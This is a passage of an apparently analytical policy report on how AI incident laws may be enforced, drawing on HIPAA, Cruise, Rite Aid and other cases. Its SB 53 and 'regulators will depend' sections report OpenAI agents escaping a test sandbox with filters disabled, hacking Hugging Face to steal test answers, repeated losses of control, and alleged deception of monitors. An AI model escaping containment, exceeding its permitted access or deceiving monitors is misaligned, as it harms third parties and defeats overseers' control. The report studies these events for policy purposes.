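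The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state, was the first to fine Cruise. The CPUC did not receive the full video until October 19. Cruise offered to settle for $75,000, and the CPUC asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Cruise raised its offer to $112,500, the maximum penalty, and the CPUC imposed it in June 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). The CPUC's case also covered a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video.

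NHTSA followed in September with a $1.5 million penalty. The terms of its *Consent Order* look a lot like those of an OCR settlement. Cruise had to write a corrective action plan for its crash reporting, and NHTSA would supervise it for two years, with an option to add a third. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report where its cars had driven, what software it had changed, which traffic laws the cars had broken and how it measured safety. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

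In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence NHTSA's investigation. Cruise admitted doing so and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise ran a safety compliance program and sent them annual reports. They gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation, sharing some privileged documents and parting with the employees it considered responsible.

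All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials, or didn't tell them, after the crash. NHTSA had the video before it received the one-day report, so the omission didn't keep the facts from the agency for long. Of the four things a penalty can punish, Cruise's conduct is closest to a neglected duty, although Cruise owed that duty to regulators and not to the pedestrian. Cruise filed its reports on time, and Children's Hospital Colorado had risk analyses to show OCR, but in both cases the contents were inadequate.

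Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million. The company separately paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist (2024), so most of the money for the injury came through a private settlement, as it did at Lehigh Valley Health Network.

Regulators did respond to the danger itself, mainly by restricting Cruise's operations. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road and issued a nationwide recall. NHTSA also investigated whether the cars were defective, but closed the investigation after the recall, by which time Cruise had stopped operating altogether. Losing the permits surely hurt Cruise more than $2.1 million in fines, because driverless rides were its whole business. OCR has no comparable power to stop a hospital from treating patients.

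The Cruise cases were also much faster than OCR's. They took roughly 8, 12 and 13 months from the crash, while OCR's median in 2024 was more than five years. One reason is probably that investigators could compare the video with the written reports and see what was missing, without having to decide how safe a robotaxi should be.

In August 2025, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Any penalty would show more about how seriously NHTSA takes lateness than the Cruise case does, because Cruise filed on time.

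### Rite Aid's false matches

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system compared shoppers with a database of faces and alerted staff to apparent matches, many of which were wrong. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, employees followed customers around stores, searched them, or accused them in front of friends and family. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

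Of these cases, the FTC's December 2023 complaint against Rite Aid most resembles OCR's findings on risk analysis. It alleged that Rite Aid hadn't considered the risk of misidentifying people, including the higher risk for women and people of color. It also alleged that the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, had let stores add low-quality images, had trained staff poorly and hadn't tracked how often the matches were wrong. A hospital that never checked where its patient data was stored would have failed to assess its risks in a similar way.

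But harm mattered more here than it usually does under HIPAA, because the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The agency therefore had to describe what happened to shoppers.

Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and paid no fine. It agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them. Before using a similar system again, it must set up a program to test for and control the risks. In 2010 Rite Aid had settled with both OCR and the FTC over its handling of patients' information, and the FTC alleged that the company had since violated the agency's 2010 order.

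Rite Aid is also the only company in these cases penalized purely as a deployer. It bought the technology from vendors, and the FTC held it responsible for checking that the technology worked in its stores.

### A hospital product's error rate

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software at the time. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a claim that its summaries almost never contained serious fabrications. Paxton's office concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

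The office relied on Texas's consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive claims about products of any kind, and didn't allege that a bad summary had hurt a patient. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. For five years, it must explain what any accuracy figure in its marketing means and how it calculated the figure, and it must warn customers about harmful uses of its products.

This case fits the four categories poorly because Pieces's alleged failure was neglecting its duty to be accurate with its customers, not lacking a required document or skipping a required analysis. It also shows that a regulator can open a case over an advertisement without waiting for an incident, which OCR almost never does. The hospitals faced no charges, though a hospital that relied on the figure without checking it would have had a weak defense if a patient had been hurt.

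### Italy's privacy fines

Italy's data protection authority was unusually quick to act against chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It gave OpenAI the same order at the end of March, about ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' information. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after making changes.

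The fines took much longer. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, hadn't been transparent enough with users, had no adequate way to keep out young children, and hadn't notified the authority of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision in March 2026, so this fine is weak evidence of what a regulator can make a company pay.

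In May 2025, the authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka for similar reasons, including the lack of a legal basis, a poor privacy policy and no working age check.

In most of these violations, the company neglected a duty to its users. The exception is the violation over legal basis, which is partly about analysis, because EU privacy law expects a company to work out why it is allowed to use people's data before using it. The authority didn't have to prove that ChatGPT or Replika had injured any particular person.

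### The first test of SB 53

Regulators have had one obvious chance to seek a penalty under the new AI laws, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and about 700 took part, according to Mission Local. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it began and made it public on July 21.

California decided that the attack wasn't reportable under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state emergency office that receives the reports, told lawmakers on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold." State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have accepted his broader original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it that August (Constantin, 2026,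 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI anyway and then served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, he sued the company.

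The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public by claiming to have strong safeguards, and broke its own internal policies.

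The older laws may let Bonta ask for more than the capped fines in SB 53's penalty section (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). He is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

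Bonta also faults OpenAI's candor, as regulators did with Cruise. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. He also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Some of those 80 incidents might be closer to SB 53's definition than the Hugging Face attack was, because the definition includes some deception of the developer. Boone quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior." Nobody outside OpenAI and the state can tell whether any of the incidents qualifies, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. The state's first anonymized totals are due in 2027.

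In the clearest public allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a possible violation of the law. It could count as a missing document, a broken promise in OpenAI's own framework, or both. The Midas Project could look for the assessments online, without an incident or a subpoena. But the claim can lead to a fine only if the attorney general takes it up.

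Other states are also using older law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The New York and Illinois frontier AI laws aren't in force yet.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for the most capable models only since August 2026. It has received at least one incident report, which OpenAI filed over a hijacked German wiki, as TNW reported. OpenAI filed it even though no reporting deadline obviously applied, so some companies may report more than the law clearly requires while they wait to see how regulators behave.

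### The tally

The table leaves out the pending lawsuits. Its times run from the crash for Cruise, from the end of the facial recognition program for Rite Aid, and from the authority's first order for the two Italian cases.

| Company and regulator | Main charge | Result | Months | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, CPUC | Withheld the full account of a crash | $112,500 | 8 | Neglected duty |
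| Cruise, NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and two years of supervision | 12 | Neglected duty |
| Cruise, federal prosecutors | False record | $500,000 and a deferred prosecution | 13 | Neglected duty |
| Rite Aid, FTC | Didn't assess or control the risk of false matches | Five-year ban, no fine | 41 | Absent analysis, with harm |
| Pieces, Texas attorney general | Misleading accuracy claims | Five years of disclosures, no fine | Unknown | Neglected duty |
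| OpenAI, Italian authority | No proper legal basis, poor transparency, unreported breach | €15 million, reportedly annulled | 21 | Neglected duty |
| Luka, Italian authority | No legal basis, poor transparency, no age check | €5 million | 27 | Neglected duty |

Four of the seven penalties were for incomplete or misleading statements, but three of those came from a single crash. Counting each company once leaves five cases, two about statements, two about privacy duties and one about risk assessment. Five cases are far too few to establish a pattern, especially since the regulators have different powers and work in different countries.

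The mix of charges also depends on which laws regulators could use. Texas's consumer protection law is about deception, so a case under it will be about what a company said. Most of the companies in the table had no duty like HIPAA's to analyze the risks of the AI system at issue, so the shortage of risk analysis cases doesn't show that AI regulators would ignore a bad analysis if the law required a good one.

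## How are AI incident laws likely to be enforced?

AI regulators will probably penalize the same sort of failures that OCR does, such as a skipped duty or an incomplete report. OCR focuses on these process failures mainly because they're the easiest to prove, and AI regulators have the same reason to. But AI regulators will probably act much faster and against far fewer companies. OCR is slow and rarely makes anyone pay mostly because it has too many organizations to watch, while the state frontier AI laws cover only a small number of developers.

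### Is OCR typical?

A forecast based on one office might only describe that office's habits, so a second law is a useful comparison. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 requires hospitals to examine anyone who comes to an emergency department and to stabilize anyone who has an emergency condition. Congress passed it to stop hospitals from "dumping" patients who couldn't pay. One HHS agency investigates complaints, and the department's inspector general then decides whether to seek a fine.

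Zuabi, Weiss and Langdorf (2016), in *Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) 2002-15*, counted 192 settlements from 2002 to 2015. Investigators found violations in about 40% of 6,035 investigations, but the number of settlements was only 3.2% of the number of investigations. Even that figure is somewhat too high, because it includes settlements from 2002 onward but investigations only from 2004. Hospitals paid about $33,000 on average and admitted no guilt. None lost its federal funding, although the law allows that.

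The charges also resemble those in OCR's cases. Three-quarters of the settlements cited a failure to screen a patient. Only about 16% involved a patient turned away over insurance or money, the abuse that prompted the law. One likely reason is that a hospital's records can show whether anyone examined the patient, while its motive for turning someone away is much harder to prove. But failing to examine a sick person is a lapse in care as well as in procedure, so these cases are closer to OCR's fines for withholding medical records than to its fines for poor risk analysis.

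Enforcement also declined. McKenna, Purtle and colleagues (2018), in *Examining EMTALA*, found that settlements fell from 46 in 2002 to 6 in 2015, even though the inspector general's budget didn't shrink in the years they could check. Zuabi and colleagues, using the same website, counted a peak of 30 in 2003. The decline might mean that hospitals behaved better or that officials lost interest.

So OCR isn't the only health regulator that investigates a lot but rarely makes anyone pay. This comparison is limited, though, because HHS enforces both laws and each covers thousands of organizations. Neither shows how a regulator acts when it oversees only a few companies.

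### What caused each pattern

The health record is only a good guide to AI enforcement where the same causes are present.

| Pattern under HIPAA | Likely cause | Do AI regulators share the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Most paid cases start with self-reports | OCR can't see inside organizations and audits few of them | Mostly, but victims and journalists may expose more |
| Few cases end in a payment | Too many cases for the staff, and many organizations fix the problem | Partly |
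| Findings are about process | Documents are easy to check, and OCR needn't prove harm | Yes |
| Organizations settle | The sums are too small to justify a long fight | Partly |
| Cases take years | A backlog and a six-year time limit | Much less |
| Campaigns focus on one narrow duty | OCR uses a few cases to warn thousands of organizations | Not for frontier developers, but probably for high-risk systems |

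### Regulators will still depend on what companies reveal

Regulators can't see what happens inside an AI company's test systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog post. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted after the attack that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed sandbox escapes. Other developers may have had none, or may not have disclosed them.

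A company may disclose only some of its incidents. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Formal incident reports will probably matter less than they do under HIPAA, though. OCR automatically reviews large health breaches when they are reported. California decided that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable, but its attorney general investigated anyway. The EU's AI Office has set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More AI cases may therefore start with a victim, an employee or a news story.

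However a case starts, someone has to check the company's account. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and public bodies verify the developers' claims. Verifying those claims requires staff and technical skill. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), similarly argues that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

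Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. In the payment card industry, the bank that monitors a merchant's data security also earns money from that merchant, which creates a conflict of interest. Park and Hastings report that only 32.4% of organizations fully complied with the industry's security standard in 2022, and they recommend an independent supervisor. Their comparison can't show that the banks' conflict of interest caused the low compliance. Illinois's rules on auditors' independence should reduce the risk of a similar conflict, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

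### A few companies to watch

AI regulators also have few staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). But OCR's staff are stretched much further, with hundreds of complaints a year for each investigator, while the EU unit would have almost two people per company if it had to watch 20 companies.

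The early pace of enforcement fits this. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. It had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had asked both companies follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what had changed since. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open as early as that month. By comparison, California sued in less than four months.

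Regulators also have more reason to hurry. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable model. At OCR's median pace, a case about the July attack would end in about November 2031, and by then an order to fix those models would be worthless. To stay useful, an order has to cover how the company tests and monitors all its models.

Enforcement that starts quickly may still take a long time to finish, and smaller matters may get no attention. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance." Ten months later, no penalty had followed. State attorneys general enforce hundreds of other laws, so they have to weigh an AI company's missing document against all their other work.

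The number of penalties will probably stay small too, even if each company is much more likely to be penalized than under HIPAA. There are few developers to penalize, and regulators can often get what they want without a fine. For example, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That threat gives developers a strong reason to fix problems early, and the regulator may close the case once they do, as OCR usually does.

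OCR's enforcement campaigns seem the least likely pattern to carry over to frontier developers. OCR publicizes one small clinic's missing risk analysis because it can't write to every clinic in the country. The AI Office can send its questions to each major provider, and has started doing so.

This changes when the EU's high-risk rules take effect, starting in December 2027. They will cover many more companies, including makers of hiring tools and medical devices. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but only eight member states had named their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Regulators with too many companies and too few staff would be in OCR's position, and the history of health privacy enforcement is probably a better guide to them than to the officials overseeing OpenAI.

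### Process is even easier to prove than cause

The state AI laws have no equivalent of HIPAA's "accurate and thorough" standard. SB 53 only requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed developers' frameworks must be.

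Regulators would have to judge, for example, whether a developer monitors its models adequately. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Experts could argue for months about whether that is adequate. But if a company's framework promises that a person will review every alert, an investigator only has to find out whether that happened.

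Working out what caused an incident is harder still. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had turned off its safety filters to measure how well its models could hack. KQED reports that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. A regulator could blame the models' training, the disabled filters, the flawed service or the lack of supervision, so the cause is much more open to dispute than when a thief takes a laptop. OpenAI also holds most of the evidence.

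I would expect this difficulty to push regulators further toward process, and California's complaint already shows some of this.

The complaint calls the attack foreseeable. The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state could prove either of the last two claims without explaining why the models attacked Hugging Face.

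The EU has the best chance of penalizing an analysis for being weak, because the AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. But in the first such case, the Commission would have to establish what the state of the art is, so it may prefer to start with a simpler case, such as one over a misleading answer to its questions.

### More enforcers, more money and more politics

OCR is a single specialist office, but a frontier developer may face three state attorneys general under the new laws, others under older laws, and the Commission. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

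The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected, and voters care about AI. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that concerns about AI and data centers helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November 2026. An attorney general gets much more attention for suing OpenAI than for fining an obscure developer over a late form. Enforcement may therefore be less even than OCR's, with a few prominent cases separated by long periods without any.

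Whether companies settle depends on what a regulator asks for. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and most would probably pay it to end the matter. California's suit against OpenAI could cost far more. It seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also wants control over how OpenAI tests its models, which OpenAI may care about more than the money.

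AI companies have also shown that they will go to court early. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). But a trial could make a company's internal messages public, which is a good reason to settle.

### Six predictions

The percentages below are rough judgments, not the output of a model.

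| Prediction | Check by | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's first public summary shows fewer than ten critical safety incidents | March 31, 2027 | 75% |
| The Commission opens a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic over the 2026 incidents | March 31, 2027 | 75% |
| No developer has paid a penalty under the California, New York or Illinois frontier law | December 31, 2027 | 65% |
| The first such penalty, if there is one, is mainly for a late or missing report or document, or for breaking a published framework | December 31, 2030 | 75% |
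| California's suit against OpenAI has ended in a settlement | December 31, 2028 | 60% |
| If the Commission opens an investigation by March 2027, it has reached a final decision | December 31, 2028 | 60% |

California's emergency office must start publishing anonymized summaries of incident reports by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The number of reports should be low because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. But it could be high if developers report doubtful cases to be safe. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI did this in the EU.

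The Commission seems close to opening a formal investigation, but it may be unsure of its legal basis. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Commission might accept promises from both companies rather than risk losing its first case.

State penalties will probably take longer, because California chose older laws for its biggest case and the other two states are only starting. If a penalty does come sooner, it will most likely be in a very small case. New York's new office can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, so one company's carelessness could lead to an early penalty.

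The prediction about what the first state penalty will punish is safer than it looks, because these laws don't punish harm in itself. The main alternative is a penalty for a false statement, which could easily come first because regulators have repeatedly pursued AI companies for giving misleading accounts, as they did with Cruise.

A settlement in the OpenAI case would follow the usual pattern in health care, where most organizations would rather pay than fight. The two sides could fail to settle if a judge dismisses the public nuisance claim, which would reduce OpenAI's legal risk, or if they can't agree on who supervises the company's testing.

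A final EU decision by the end of 2028 would come within about two and a half years of the incidents, less than half OCR's median time. Long disputes over access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's records could easily delay it, as could pressure from the US government.

A catastrophe could change most of this. If an AI system killed hundreds of people, an attorney general would be unlikely to settle for a fine for a late report. Prosecutors would look for charges that addressed the deaths, and legislators would probably rewrite the laws within months. Health privacy enforcement offers only a weak precedent. OCR's largest settlement followed what was then the largest health data breach, but its settlements and fines have been for privacy and security failures, so they don't show how a regulator would respond to mass deaths.

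## What will companies that deploy AI optimize for?

Companies that deploy AI will probably work hardest at limiting their liability to customers, patients and business partners, and at keeping good records to show investigators. Regulators' fines are too small and too unlikely to justify much effort on their own. Some of the cheapest ways to limit liability also prevent injuries, but others hide injuries or shift their cost to someone else.

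### How much is it worth paying to avoid a fine?

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) closed 797 compliance reviews in 2024, and 13 of them led to payments totaling $8,763,831, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification*. From these figures, a hospital can estimate that a review carries a 1.6% chance of paying an average of $674,000, which is an expected payment of roughly $11,000. A hospital that spent $50,000 just to avoid that payment would lose money on average, even if the spending removed the risk completely.

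The average may fall further. OCR investigators indicated in late 2025 that they might handle more large breaches with technical assistance, according to BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026), a law firm's review of its own cases.

But $11,000 leaves out most of what a breach costs. Solara paid $3 million to OCR and $9.76 million to its customers in a class action, according to The HIPAA Journal. Inmediata paid $250,000 to OCR and $1.125 million in a class action. It also paid $1.4 million to the states that investigated it, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Multistate Settlement with Health Care Clearinghouse Inmediata* (2023). OCR received 24% of Solara's payments and 9% of Inmediata's. These payments don't include the cost of repairs, and Inmediata must also have an outside firm assess its security every year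 for five years.

Lawsuits are also much more common than OCR payments. BakerHostetler's clients notified people of 482 incidents in 2025, and 68 of those incidents (14%) led to at least one lawsuit, up from 9% in 2024, according to Business Wire. The firm's clients come from every industry, so the comparison with OCR's 1.6% is rough.

Health care breaches cost an average of $6.64 million in IBM's 2026 survey, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*. That is about 600 times the expected OCR payment. Across all industries, nearly two-thirds of the cost came from detecting and handling the breach and from lost business, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. A small clinic would usually lose far less than the average, but a hospital has good financial reasons to protect its data even if OCR never investigates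 it.

The fine matters even less to a large AI developer. A first violation of the California, New York or Illinois law costs at most $1 million, so if the states imposed fines at OCR's 1.6% rate, the expected fine would be at most about $16,000 per incident. The states' rate would surely be higher, because they have only a few developers to watch. But even if a $1 million fine were certain, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would take in that much in less than 18 hours. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher based on the Midas Project's tracking of AI companies, reports that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026, or $1 million in less than half an hour.

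Large developers therefore have more reason to worry about court orders, private lawsuits and EU fines of up to 3% of turnover. A hospital or bank that only uses a frontier model has no obligations under the three state laws. Its risks come from its patients or customers, its industry's rules and its contract with the developer.

### Dated assessments and early repairs

A recently dated risk assessment is the cheapest protection. Health organizations have reason to keep one ready because OCR often faults their risk analyses. Lawyers now want these assessments to cover AI too. Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR's continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026) advises medical practices to include chatbots and AI scribes, which transcribe conversations with patients, in their yearly analysis.

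A first assessment probably prevents some injuries, because the company has to find out which AI tools its staff use. BakerHostetler warns that employees often paste company data into unapproved tools. But an assessment helps only if it describes the system now in use. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, and the new version scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those it had done on the earlier model. Gallagher reports that Google later said further evaluations had confirmed the new version was safe to launch.

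Fixing the fault before the regulator closes the case is also cheap, and it does more to reduce harm. Of the 670 organizations that took corrective action in OCR's 2024 reviews, about 98% paid nothing. AI companies have a similar incentive, since NHTSA closed its investigation into whether Cruise's cars were defective after Cruise recalled them. But a company tends to fix only what the investigator is asking about. At Children's Hospital Colorado, for example, intruders got in a different way the second time.

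### Deciding what counts as an incident

A company can avoid reporting an incident by deciding that nothing reportable happened. Under HIPAA, the organization makes that decision first, although the authorities may disagree later (*2nd settlement triggered by 2017 ransomware attack*, 2024). OCR learned of the ransomware attack on Cascade Eye and Skin Centers from a complaint. Dissent (2024) found no news coverage of the attack from the time and no entry for it on HHS's public list of breaches (*HHS Office for Civil Rights Settles Ransomware Cybersecurity Investigation for $250,000*).

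The AI laws leave developers more room for this because three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws require actual harm. Some companies have already read their own safety rules narrowly. In August 2025 xAI published a framework saying it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher. OpenAI's cautious report on the German wiki is a counterexample.

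If a hospital reads the definition of an incident narrowly and decides that a software error doesn't count, the next hospital to use the software may not learn about the error until it injures a patient.

Sending the findings to lawyers can have the same effect inside a company. After cyberattacks, lawyers often keep investigators' conclusions from the people who run the network. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that even insurers often can't tell which safeguards a client had in place, because the lawyers they supply don't always want that recorded. Schwarcz and Wolff expect greater AI liability to encourage similar behavior.

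There is less direct evidence from AI companies so far. Privilege may make employees more candid with a lawyer than they would be in an email that a court could later see. A company could keep most of that benefit by protecting the legal advice but giving engineers a full account of the technical cause.

### Promises that are hard to break

The state AI laws penalize a developer for breaking its own published framework, so a cautious developer will promise less. The law firm BakerHostetler already gives similar advice on privacy. It warns companies not to promise in their privacy policies to follow foreign laws that don't apply to them, because regulators may call the promise misleading and plaintiffs may treat it as a commitment.

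Anthropic has separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It says the voluntary policy reflects its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Gallagher objects that the legally binding document defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

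OpenAI's framework shows how unclear wording can protect a company. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. That classification seemed to trigger the framework's safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Gallagher reports that two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

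This problem is smaller under HIPAA because a clinic can't weaken the "accurate and thorough" requirement by writing a vaguer policy. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent," although catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

Precise promises can also create bad incentives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding one could force a costly slowdown. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but a strict threshold does give the people measuring a model a reason to hope for a low score. Vague promises remove that pressure but leave a regulator with little to enforce, and they don't by themselves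 prevent injuries.

### Who pays when the tool fails

Many deployers will try to make their vendors pay. HIPAA already requires contracts with vendors that handle patient information. Vendors accounted for 35% of the incidents that BakerHostetler handled for health care clients in 2025. But a contract is worth little if the vendor can't pay, which may have been true of MMG Fusion.

The largest AI vendors are pushing liability onto their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. Developers often exempt intellectual property claims from such caps, but not claims for bodily injury or discrimination. Under terms like these, a hospital that paid $200,000 a year for a model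 and owed an injured patient $5 million could recover at most $200,000 from the developer.

A contract that shifts the cost of an injury to another party doesn't prevent the injury, and it can make injuries more likely if the company best able to fix the model pays almost nothing. A contract helps more if it requires the vendor to disclose error rates and report faults quickly, but a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get those terms.

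Insurers could end up setting the practical standard, as they sometimes did in cybersecurity, though they may be bad at checking whether safeguards work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication common. Schwarcz and Wolff are more skeptical, because insurers rely on questionnaires that miss how a client has set up its safeguards. Children's Hospital Colorado could probably have told an insurer truthfully that it used two-factor authentication, even though its help desk had turned it off for the account that intruders entered.

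For now, many insurers are preparing to avoid AI risk altogether. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies in January 2026, as the law firm Fenwick explains. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to press reports that CSIS cites. A few insurers cover AI risk under certain conditions. Beazley asks applicants about their AI governance, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Munich Re's approach is more likely to reduce harm, because the insurer examines the tool and loses money if it fails. An exclusion may discourage some risky uses, but it leaves injured people with a claim against a company that may be unable to pay.

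### A triage tool that misses patients with diabetes

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI tool that reads intake notes and flags the patients who need urgent care. It works less well for people with diabetes, who are more likely to have a heart attack without the usual chest pain. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Urgent patients | Per year | Share flagged | Missed |
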